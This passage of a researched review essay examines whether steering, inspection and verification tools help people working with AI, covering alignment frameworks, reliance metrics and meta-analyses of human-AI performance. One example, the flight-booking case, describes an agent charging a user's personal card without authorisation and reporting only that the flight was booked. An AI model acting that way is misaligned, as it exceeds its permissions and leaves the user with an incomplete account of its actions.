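# Whether steering, inspection and verification tools in AI interfaces help the people who use them

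## What interactive alignment is and what it is compared with

Interactive alignment means bringing an AI into line with what a user wants while the user is working with it, through the interface rather than training. Steering tools let the user change what the AI does or how it does it, for instance by editing its plan. Inspection tools show how the AI reached its result, and verification tools help the user check whether the result is right. Many products have none of these tools. In a fully automated design, the AI works from request to result without the user stepping in, and in an opaque design, the user sees the result but not how the AI reached it.

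Steering, inspection and verification tools reliably make people feel more in control. They improve results and help people catch the AI's errors only under some conditions.

### Asking for an outcome

For most of the history of computing, people gave a program one command at a time and looked at the effect of each. Nielsen (2023), in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, contrasted this with "intent-based outcome specification", in which the user describes the result and leaves the steps to the machine. Nielsen's example is a magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit on an airless planet. An illustrator using Photoshop in 2021 would have needed hundreds of commands to produce it, whereas Bing Image Creator returned four candidates in a few seconds. But Nielsen did not like the space suits and could only try to fix them by asking again. People who do not know how the machine produced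 a result can find it harder to correct.

A person who gives commands one at a time checks the work along the way, almost without noticing, while a person who asks for an outcome must do all the checking at the end. Nielsen's later essay *Intent by Discovery* describes this as a change from operator to supervisor, in which carrying out the task becomes easy and judging the result becomes the bottleneck.

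The psychologist Donald Norman named the two difficulties. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person wants and the instructions a machine will accept. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the machine displays and what the person needs to know to tell whether they got what they wanted. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) illustrates the gulf of evaluation with a water tank. A user wants to control how fast the water rises, but the gauge shows only the current level, so the user has to take readings over time and work out the rate mentally. A gauge that displayed the rate would save the user this calculation without adding information, since the rate can already be worked out from the changing level.

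Hutchins and colleagues also noticed that long practice can make a poor interface feel direct even though the gulf has not narrowed. Users then credit the system with work they are doing themselves. This is a reason to be careful with AI tools, because their most dependable effect is on how people feel.

### Three kinds of alignment

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) adapts Norman's gulfs to machines that take requests for outcomes. It begins with a three-step cycle in which the user tells the AI what outcome they want, the AI interprets the request and acts on it, and the user assesses the output and decides what to do next. Each step has its own kind of alignment, and the request "Write a TODO app", typed into a coding assistant, illustrates all three.

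*Specification alignment* is agreement on what the AI is to produce. The request leaves out the programming language, the platform and the features. The assistant can reply with its own interpretation, such as an app in JavaScript and HTML in which people can add and delete items, and a user who also wanted due dates can then ask for them. Specification alignment concerns whether the AI has understood the request, not the quality of its work. An image generator may produce a photorealistic picture and still omit half of what the user asked for. The assistant can also correct the user's expectations, for example by saying that it cannot write in a language that was missing from its training.

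*Process alignment* is agreement on how the AI will produce the result. For example, a coding assistant names the libraries and coding style it will use, and the user can object or decide to write part of the code in order to learn. A flight-booking example in *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) shows why process alignment needs separate treatment. An agent (an AI that takes actions on a user's behalf) finds a suitable flight, discovers that the company payment account has expired, charges the user's personal card instead and reports only that the flight is booked. The agent booked the right flight, but the user had not authorised it to choose who pays.

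*Evaluation alignment* means helping the user verify and understand what the AI produced. The assistant might run the to-do app in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, so that the user can try adding and deleting items. It might also add comments to the code. Terry and colleagues distinguish helping users verify output from helping them understand it, and regard the second as a much stronger requirement. For example, a user can confirm that the delete button works without knowing why it does.

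Specification corresponds roughly to the gulf of execution, and evaluation to the gulf of evaluation. Process relates to both, because the display of steps that lets users redirect the AI also helps them judge its answer. A single feature can therefore be both a steering tool and a verification tool, which makes it hard to tell which function helped the user.

The order of the cycle is flexible. Terry and colleagues point out that users and AI can settle both specification and process before the AI acts, while it acts, or after it has finished. If editing code is as quick as editing a description of it, a coding assistant may do well to write the app first and ask the user questions afterwards. Where an action is costly, dangerous or impossible to undo, they want the user to confirm the specification beforehand. They don't say that the timing of evaluation is flexible and tie it to the output,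 but an agent that works in many steps produces intermediate outputs, which a user can check before the job is finished. They call for "appropriate levels of alignment" rather than settling everything in advance, and cite the code-completion product Copilot, which lets programmers ignore suggestions they do not want.

Long and Chilton have since extended the framework to longer use, asking what an agent should carry over from past work with a user and how users revise their expectations of the agent. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) uses the framework's three kinds of alignment to name failures that tests of a model alone cannot detect. For example, a model may score well on truthfulness but still fail at evaluation alignment if its users cannot verify its answers. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI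 Alignment*, uses the term "evaluation alignment" differently, for interfaces that collect people's judgements so that developers can train a model on them. Such interfaces may improve a later model, whereas interactive alignment concerns the user's current task.

### The claim and the study behind it

Terry and colleagues make both a conceptual claim and the empirical claim that systems with alignment mechanisms provide "an enhanced user experience compared to systems that lack these mechanisms". They support the empirical claim with case studies of the image generators Midjourney and PromptPaint, of Copilot, and of a research prototype for spreadsheets. The case studies describe features and explain why each should be useful. The paper contains no controlled comparison of its own, and the only evidence it cites from users is one experiment on the spreadsheet prototype.

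*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) reports that experiment. An Excel add-in passed a user's request to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, then ran the code and showed the result but not the code. Twenty-four people worked on three data tasks while thinking aloud. For half of them, the add-in translated the code back into plain-language steps, which they could edit and resubmit. The other half got general guidance on how to phrase a query.

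Everyone in both groups finished every task. The group with the editable steps took about 33 minutes on average and the other group about 28, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants were thinking aloud, which distorts timings. The groups also did not differ significantly in the number of queries they needed, in workload or in rated usability. The evidence of benefits came from interviews and from watching people work. One participant asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, saw from the steps that the AI had searched the "Host City" column, and redirected it to the "Winner" column. People with the editable steps were also better at recognising a half-right answer and building on it, and they said they grew more confident and felt they could steer the system.

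So the study gives some support to the claim about experience. It gives none to a claim about better results, but every participant succeeded, so success rates could not reveal a difference between the groups. The study also cannot show what happens when a system has no alignment mechanisms, because both groups had help getting their requests across.

### Four comparisons

A tool helps if it does better than some alternative. User studies compare tools with four main alternatives, and each comparison tests something different.

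The oldest comparison is with a person working without AI. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes one such study by Vaithilingam and colleagues. Programmers preferred working with a language model, but their speed and success rate did not consistently improve, because debugging and making sense of the generated code offset the gains. This kind of comparison helps a manager decide whether to buy the AI, but it does not isolate the effect of any one interface feature, because one condition includes the whole AI and the other has none of it.

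Comparing people who use AI with the AI alone tests whether the user's involvement improves the result. Meta-analyses distinguish augmentation, where people with AI outperform people without it, from synergy, a harder standard where they also outperform the AI alone.

Designers of new interfaces usually want to know whether their tool improves on a plain chat window. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested this with 18 people doing data analysis. One new tool showed the AI's assumptions and code one step at a time for editing. The other divided the whole task into editable assumptions, an editable plan and code. The baseline, which resembled ChatGPT with code execution, attempted the entire task and then took follow-up requests. Participants felt significantly more in control with the two new tools and found it easier to intervene, correct and verify, but task success and completion time did not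 differ.

Interactive agents are often compared with agents whose work the user checks only at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points took less total time than confirming it once at the end, and saved the most time when the agent had gone wrong early. Most participants (81%) agreed that the intermediate checks reduced errors, though this figure measures opinion rather than the number of errors. One participant explained that with a single check at the end, "I don't know which step to check." Users checked the work in both conditions, so the experiment tests the timing of checks but not whether checking is worth the effort.

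A tool that improves on plain chat may still do worse than full automation, though people easily confuse the two comparisons. Suppose an AI working alone gets 90 of 100 analyses right. People using plain chat talk it out of some of its correct answers and finish with 80, while people with an editable plan finish with 86. An experiment that includes only the two groups of people will correctly report that the plan improved accuracy, but leaving the AI alone would have been more accurate and taken none of the users' time. If the AI alone gets only 50 right, the same tool may raise the total well above that.

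Which of these situations applies depends on the model and the tasks. Choosing tasks that the AI is known to fail favors any tool that lets a person step in. Better models reduce this advantage, so a 2023 result with Codex doesn't establish how much a user's corrections add to a model several generations newer. A partial remedy is to estimate how well the AI does alone, which researchers can do without running more sessions if their chat baseline attempts the whole task. They can score its first answers, before any follow-up.

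Accuracy is not the only thing that matters. The traveller whose agent charged the wrong card has a complaint that a count of correct bookings would not show.

### Trust and reliance

Many studies measure what people think of the AI, or what they do with its answers, instead of the quality of the finished work. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Trust is therefore an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, and reliance is behaviour.

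Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant for the last train home on a Sunday, and it answers 23:10. Trust is how far the traveller believes in the assistant, and reliance is whether they plan the evening around 23:10. If the last train actually leaves at 22:40 and they turn up for the later one, that is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong output. If the 23:10 does run but they doubt it and pay for a taxi, that is under-reliance, which means rejecting right output. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones, and it takes many journeys to establish. A traveller who follows all of twenty answers, eighteen of them correct, gets home by train on most evenings without ever telling a right answer from a wrong one. Researchers have formulas meant to separate that kind of compliance from judgement.

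How much people trust an AI system can also differ from how much they rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, notes that people may rely on a system they distrust because they have no choice, and may trust one highly because it agrees with them. High trust ratings therefore do not show that people are accepting the right answers. Asking people whether they over-rely on AI is unlikely to help, because over-reliance is typically unintentional (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025).

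An inspection tool can do harm here. If the assistant displays a tidy list of the timetables it consulted, the traveller may feel surer of the 23:10 departure when the train actually leaves at 22:40. Being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants is false confidence, but it would count as an improvement on a trust questionnaire. Long and Chilton warn designers against assuming that more trust, less checking or wider delegation is a benefit in itself. The evidence so far supports their warning. Across the interventions and conditions in their 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect.

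## How to measure whether a tool helped

Studies of AI interfaces usually measure some mix of accuracy, time, workload, preference, trust, confidence and reliance. Results on these measures often conflict, because users can feel in control, or step in, without catching an error. Whether a tool appears to work can therefore depend on which measure a study uses.

### Accuracy, time and workload

Accuracy is the share of finished work that is right. It comes closest to what most people want from a tool, but measuring it requires knowing the right answer. Essays and travel plans have no single right answer, so researchers must rely on judges' grades. Accuracy alone cannot show whether people evaluated the AI's answers or simply accepted them.

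Completion time is easy to record but hard to interpret. People may finish sooner because a tool makes checking quicker or because it makes checking feel unnecessary. Counting errors helps to separate these explanations, provided the recorded time includes any time people spend repairing the AI's work.

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own success. People can misjudge their own success. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had earlier worked with an AI rated their success in a round without it higher than people who had never had its help, but they did not perform reliably better. Ratings of success correlated with actual results at r = 0.41, so they accounted for about 17% of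 the variation. Because the total NASA-TLX score includes this rating, it partly reflects how well people think they did.

A high workload score is not necessarily bad either. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 knowledge workers wrote two briefs with an AI. For the first brief, about half had on-screen controls that prompted them to specify their goal and break the task down before the AI wrote a draft. This group wrote better briefs than the others and kept their advantage on the second brief, when nobody had the controls. They also rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding, so a company that chose features by satisfaction scores would have dropped the controls.

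### What people prefer and what helps them

In an older experiment, most people preferred the type of AI explanation with which they caught fewer errors. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, recommended an answer and explained it with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Sixty-five people used both versions. Most (63%) preferred the ingredient lists, and on average participants trusted that version more. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and only 48% of the time with the lists. When the AI was right, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the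 two versions.

Ratings were of some use in this experiment. Compared with a bare recommendation, explanations raised trust and also raised overall accuracy from 68% to 74%. But the ratings failed to help with a finer choice designers also face, between two plausible versions to build.

In a companion experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 183 other people to predict what the AI would answer instead of judging the meals themselves. The preference reversed, with 62% choosing the photographs, and accuracy was the same with both versions. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can ignore the explanation when making their own decision. A test of how well people understand an AI may therefore be a poor guide to how well they use it.

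The AI in these experiments was a simulation that predates today's chatbots. Kewenig and colleagues also found a gap between ratings and performance, using current generative AI and a much larger sample.

### Trust and confidence

Users need to trust an AI more where it is reliable and less where it is not, so higher trust is not always a good result. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias than when truthful explanations revealed it. The misleading explanations would have scored higher on a trust questionnaire.

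Trust ratings are also a weak guide to behaviour, so researchers who want to know whether people accept an AI's advice have to observe it directly. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, trust ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people agreed with the AI's advice. Across all participants, people who trusted the AI more also agreed with it more. But within each of the three groups the paper reports separately, they agreed with it less, although the relationship was not significant in one group.

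Confidence is informative when researchers compare it with accuracy. People who are 90% sure on average and right 70% of the time are overconfident by 20 percentage points. A tool that raises both figures by five points leaves that gap unchanged, while one that raises only confidence produces false confidence. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes an experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which background information made people surer of their own judgements even when the information was wrong.

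### Formulas for reliance

Researchers measure reliance by counting the answers that people accept and reject. The two basic rates are:

- **Over-reliance rate** = wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers
- **Under-reliance rate** = right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers

A study needs to measure both over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice), since a user who rejects everything has an over-reliance rate of zero. Merging the two into one score can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the higher score was not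 evidence of better judgement.

The basic rates also credit the AI with agreement that it did not cause. If a user already thinks the answer is B and the AI recommends B, accepting it reveals nothing about the AI's effect. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore had people answer first, see the advice and then answer again. Their two measures leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree:

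- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the user was wrong, the AI was right and the user switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the user was wrong and the AI was right
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the user was right, the AI was wrong and the user kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the user was right and the AI was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Suppose the AI gives correct advice in 100 cases. The user starts with the right answer in 70 of them and keeps it. In the other 30, the user starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's answer in 9. The under-reliance rate is 21 ÷ 100, or 21%, which may look tolerable. But RAIR is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%, so the user ignored the advice in most of the cases where it could have helped.

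Schemmer and colleagues found a RAIR of about that size. They asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice from a text classifier. For half of the participants, the interface also highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's prediction. The highlights raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while RSR changed little (72% without highlights, 69% with). Trust ratings were almost identical in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so the change could not have been detected from a trust questionnaire alone.

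Explanations can lower RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only showed which features mattered, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. People became more likely to switch to the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Measuring only RAIR would have made the explanations look like a success.

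Terms for reliance on AI have changed meaning from paper to paper, so readers comparing papers should check the definitions. Passi and colleagues count a user as correctly relying on the AI even when the user already had the right answer, a case Schemmer and colleagues exclude.

### A thousand answers

An invented example shows how reliance relates to accuracy. An AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. Without a tool, users accept 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. With a verification tool, they accept 87.5% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. In both cases, they correct every wrong answer they reject and replace every right answer they reject with a wrong one.

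Without the tool, users keep 760 right answers and fix 40 wrong ones. With it, they keep 700 and fix 100. Both total 800, so accuracy is 80% either way, but users have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A measure from signal detection theory, d′ ("d-prime"), measures this improvement. To calculate it, researchers convert each acceptance rate into a z-score, its position on the standard normal curve, and subtract the score for wrong answers from the score for right ones. Without the tool, d′ is 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80. With it, d′ is 1.15 − 0 = 1.15. A user who accepted right and wrong answers equally often would have a d′ of zero.

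Now keep the acceptance rates and change only the AI:

| Right answers out of 1,000 | Users without the tool | Users with the tool | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 57.5% | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| 800 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 960 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 96.0% |

The tool makes users 30 points more likely to reject a wrong answer and 7.5 points more likely to reject a right one. These effects cancel out when right answers are four times as common as wrong ones, as they are when the AI gets 800 out of 1,000 right. The tool clearly helps with a worse AI, but with the best AI it lowers accuracy by six points, and the AI alone would be more accurate than users with or without the tool.

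In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) derived a general rule for yes-or-no decisions. People can beat the AI only if the share of its answers they accept is more than twice its accuracy, minus 100%. If the AI is right 96% of the time, they must accept more than 92% of its answers. Users of the invented tool accept only 86%, so even if they rejected every wrong answer, they would be right only 90% of the time.

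The example simplifies in two ways. Acceptance rates would probably change as the AI improved. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues in which people quickly over-relied on a highly capable AI and under-relied on a weaker one. The two kinds of error also rarely do equal harm. When the AI gets 960 answers right, the tool reduces missed AI errors from 32 to 20 but raises spoilt answers from 48 to 120. A hospital might accept that exchange if a missed AI error did more than six times as much harm as a spoilt answer.

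With yes-or-no questions, rejecting a right answer always produces a wrong one. In open-ended work, a person who rejects a good paragraph may write another good one, and the loss is then the time spent writing it. Passi and colleagues also point out that generative AI's output is often partly right. A report with nine correct figures and one false one fits neither rate. Researchers can score such a report figure by figure, counting the errors that users find and the correct figures that they wrongly change.

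Passi and colleagues also question whether it is fair to judge a user by the outcome of a single case. They take an example from Fok and Weld, in which a person who is right 60% of the time consults an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in one of the rare cases it gets wrong, the formulas record over-reliance, even though following the AI was the sensible policy.

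### How far the AI changed clinicians' minds

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied measures of this kind to four medical studies. It reports 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, though the samples it describes add up to 314 clinicians. The clinicians first assessed knee MRI scans, heart traces, spinal X-rays or endoscopy videos, then saw an AI's assessment and gave their final one. Three of the four AIs were simulated, and their accuracy ranged from 70% to 80% across the four.

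In every study, the clinicians' final answers agreed with the AI's at least 71% of the time, but much of that agreement is coincidence. In the MRI study, 12 radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 80% of the time. Two people with those accuracy rates who answered yes-or-no questions independently would agree about 67% of the time. The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 71% of scans, and they changed only 6% of their answers.

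Campagner and colleagues propose an influence index to distinguish clinicians being persuaded by the AI from clinicians happening to agree with it. The index is the chance-corrected agreement between the clinician's final answer and the AI's, minus the same figure for the clinician's first answer. It was about zero for the MRI scans and 0.27 for the X-rays, the highest of the four. An AI that led clinicians to adopt its mistakes would also score high, so a high value is not good in itself.

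Other measures support Campagner and colleagues' conclusion that the MRI readers overlooked good advice too often. The readers almost never gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, the odds that they ignored it were about seven times the odds that they followed it. The group's low score of 0.28 for appropriate reliance is weaker evidence. When clinician and AI agree on a right answer, that score gives credit only if the clinician's confidence rises, so a radiologist who was already certain gets no credit.

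### What a small study allows one to say

The X-ray result is based on seven orthopaedists and 12 images. Many studies of AI tools are similarly small, and two statistics help readers interpret them.

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that readers can compare a study that counted errors with one that graded essays:

g = (mean with the tool − mean without it) ÷ pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9))

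N is the total number of people. The last term shrinks the estimate slightly, because small samples exaggerate standardised differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The value of g depends on how much people vary as well as on what the tool does. If a tool saves five minutes, g is about 0.5 in a group whose times have a standard deviation of ten minutes, and about 1 in a group where it is five minutes. Campagner and colleagues report a related figure, calculated using the spread of the unaided clinicians alone, so it is not a g.

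A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. Suppose six people use a tool and average 70 points, six others work without it and average 60, and the standard deviation is 20. The raw difference is 0.5 standard deviations, and g is 0.46. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 1.5, or from a medium-sized harm to a very large benefit. Researchers would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of half a standard deviation.

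If each of the 12 people uses both interfaces, the comparison usually becomes more precise because each person is compared with themselves, but the estimates are still rough. Suppose people save five minutes on average, with a standard deviation of ten minutes. The interval for the average saving then runs from about one minute lost to eleven minutes gained. If 9 of the 12 prefer the tool, the share of similar users who prefer it could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%. If all 12 finish the task, the true success rate could still be as low as 74%.

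A study with 12 participants can detect a very large effect or reveal that people misread a button, but it cannot establish that two interfaces are equally good. For example, the spreadsheet experiment by Liu and colleagues had 12 people in each group and found no significant difference in time. With groups that small, even an observed difference of zero would be compatible with a true effect of about 0.8 standard deviations in either direction. Collecting more decisions from the same people helps less than it seems to. Twelve radiologists who read 120 scans each make 1,440 decisions, but those decisions reflect the habits of only 12 people.

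### Design choices that decide the answer

Researchers often raise the error rate because participants have few errors to catch when the AI is nearly always right. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was 86% accurate, but selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. A participant who accepted all of its advice would have scored 50% in the experiment and about 86% on an ordinary mix of reviews. This design can test whether people switch when they should, but not whether highlights would improve decisions in normal use. Studies that choose tasks on which the AI is known to fail have the same problem.

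Planted errors may also differ from real ones. In one of Campagner and colleagues' four studies, a cardiologist wrote the AI's explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or irrelevant. The timing of errors may matter too. In the prediction experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, every participant saw the AI's errors at the same six positions in a series of 24 questions, starting with the fourth. An early error may make people more cautious for the rest of the session, whereas an AI in daily use may work well for weeks before it fails.

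Telling participants to look for errors has a similar effect, because it makes them alert when the tool is supposed to do that. Asking them to think aloud may do the same. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people talk through the meal decisions, 8 preferred the photographs of similar meals, as people in the prediction experiment had. The researchers suspect that talking made the participants reason harder. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment also thought aloud, so they may have read the AI's steps more carefully than they normally would.

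Measuring RAIR and RSR requires people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on this first answer, and many real tasks don't involve one. In a study that Buçinca and colleagues cite, Green and Chen found that having to commit to a first answer can also improve people's judgement. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with more than one step, usually starting with the person's own answer. These experiments' results may not apply to products that show the AI's answer straight away.

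People's predictions before using a tool are poor evidence of whether it helps, and in interviews they may report help that it never gave. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), researchers led people to believe that an AI was supporting them in a pointing task when none was. People expected to perform better, and most reported noticing some support, but they did not rate workload or usability significantly differently with the supposed AI than without it.

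Short sessions can miss changes in users' opinions. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) compared two assistants that gave alerts during a time-critical task. Over 20 scenes, people's helpfulness ratings held steady for one assistant and declined for the other. A study that stopped after a few scenes would have found a smaller difference. Raees and Papangelis note that few experiments follow how reliance develops over time.

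Stakes affect how much checking people think worthwhile. Schemmer and colleagues paid participants 12 cents for each correct decision, whereas a mistake at work can mean a misdiagnosis or a lost client. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people over-relied less when a right answer mattered more, for example when a mistake would mean sending their boss an unprofessional email. Low stakes may therefore exaggerate over-reliance, while planted errors and instructions to be vigilant may hide it, and these effects may not cancel out. Expertise matters too. In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and in about half, the tasks did not match their expertise. Such people may lack the knowledge to catch an error that a professional would notice without any tool.

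## Whether a person working with the AI beats the AI alone

Before choosing a tool, a designer has to decide whether a person should take part in the work. In published experiments, people working with AI do better on average than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. But a person tends to help when they are better at the task than the AI or have information it wasn't given.

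### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Each effect size is one comparison on one measure, so an experiment can supply several. People with AI outperformed people alone by g = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

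Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a score for the AI alone. In these experiments, people with AI did worse on average than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18), so there was no synergy. They still did better on average than people alone, which is called augmentation.

The −0.35 compares the person and AI working together with whichever did better alone. In some experiments that was the person, so the figure does not measure how much people worsen the AI's results. The benchmark is also slightly too high, because the partner with the higher measured average probably got some of its lead by luck. The scores mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, and a company may care about only one of these. More than 90% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so neither average is a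 good forecast for a particular product.

### How the automated review works

AI agents did nearly all the reading for *AutoAnalysis*. Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. The pipeline then adds the works that each accepted paper cites and the works that cite it. By 26 October 2026 this had produced 15,495 records. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol screened the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, running GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers and extracted the means, standard deviations and sample sizes. A statistical model then pooled the results, accounting for the fact that several can come from one experiment. The cycle repeats on a schedule, so the published averages will change.

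To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed and in English, and it had to report an experiment that measured how well people performed both alone and with generative AI. Papers that recorded only users' opinions of the system did not qualify. These rules also excluded most of the agent studies described below, which used simulated users or never measured how well the person performed alone.

The checks on the pipeline were small. The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing agent running Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed another 30. The auditor agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and its full-text disagreements all involved papers it could not open. It found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. But finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in about one paper in ten, and models from different companies can make the same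 mistake.

Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but the size of this shortfall is less certain than its direction. It shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are removed.

### Who is better at the task to begin with

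The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, had found the same pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, all of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23). The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that many of them tested simple classifiers, so the effect sizes may not describe work with current systems. The general pattern does not depend on those older classifiers, however, because *AutoAnalysis* covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier review.

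The 2024 review also found that when the person alone was better than the AI alone, the two together did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which people working with an AI did better than the AI alone on one task and worse on another. Both tasks used the same interface and the same pool of participants, and the AI was 73% accurate on each. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI.

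Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because the result depended on people knowing when to believe the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Someone who can barely tell whether a review is fake will also struggle to tell whether the AI's verdict on it is wrong. Similarly, in the invented example of 1,000 answers, the same checking tool raised accuracy with a weak AI and lowered it with a strong one.

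Experts do not always gain much from using an AI either. Margondai and colleagues cite a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In *AutoAnalysis*, people improved most over working alone when the AI was the stronger partner (p = 0.007). A strong AI can therefore help a person improve a lot and still do better without them. An organisation whose staff must make the decision, for legal or ethical reasons, should compare people using the AI with people working alone, while one that is free to automate should compare them with the AI alone. Average accuracy may also be the wrong target. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it can be worth keeping a person in radiology or bail decisions, even if average accuracy falls somewhat, if that person prevents rare but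 very serious errors.

In the 2024 review, the effect of combining people with AI also depended on the kind of task. It was negative for tasks that involved choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27). For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it came from only 34 effect sizes and its interval included zero.

### Dividing the work and explaining it

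*AutoAnalysis* found more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. It also found more augmentation in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). Neither feature made a significant difference in the 2024 review, though only three of its experiments had divided the work in advance.

Neither finding shows that dividing the work or adding an explanation causes the improvement. The analysis compares different experiments, and those that include explanations may also differ from the rest in their models, tasks and participants. For example, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. If researchers who tested explanations recruited fewer crowdworkers, explanations would appear to help even if they had no effect. Similarly, researchers may choose to divide a task when they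 already know which parts suit the AI, and that knowledge could account for the gain. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests. They treat the results as ideas for experiments.

Augmentation is also measured against people who have no AI, so it cannot isolate the effect of an explanation. Isolating that effect requires testing the same AI with and without the explanation, as Buçinca and colleagues did with photographs of meals.

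### Agents that did better with a person

Studies of agents seem to contradict the meta-analyses. In three of them, agents running GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, did better with a user than alone: *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Task | Who acted as the user | Agent alone | Agent with a user |
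|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huq and colleagues | 27 tasks on websites | Three of the researchers | 48% correct | 95% correct |
| Mozannar and colleagues | 162 research questions | GPT-4o with a written plan for each question | 30.3% correct | 51.9% correct |
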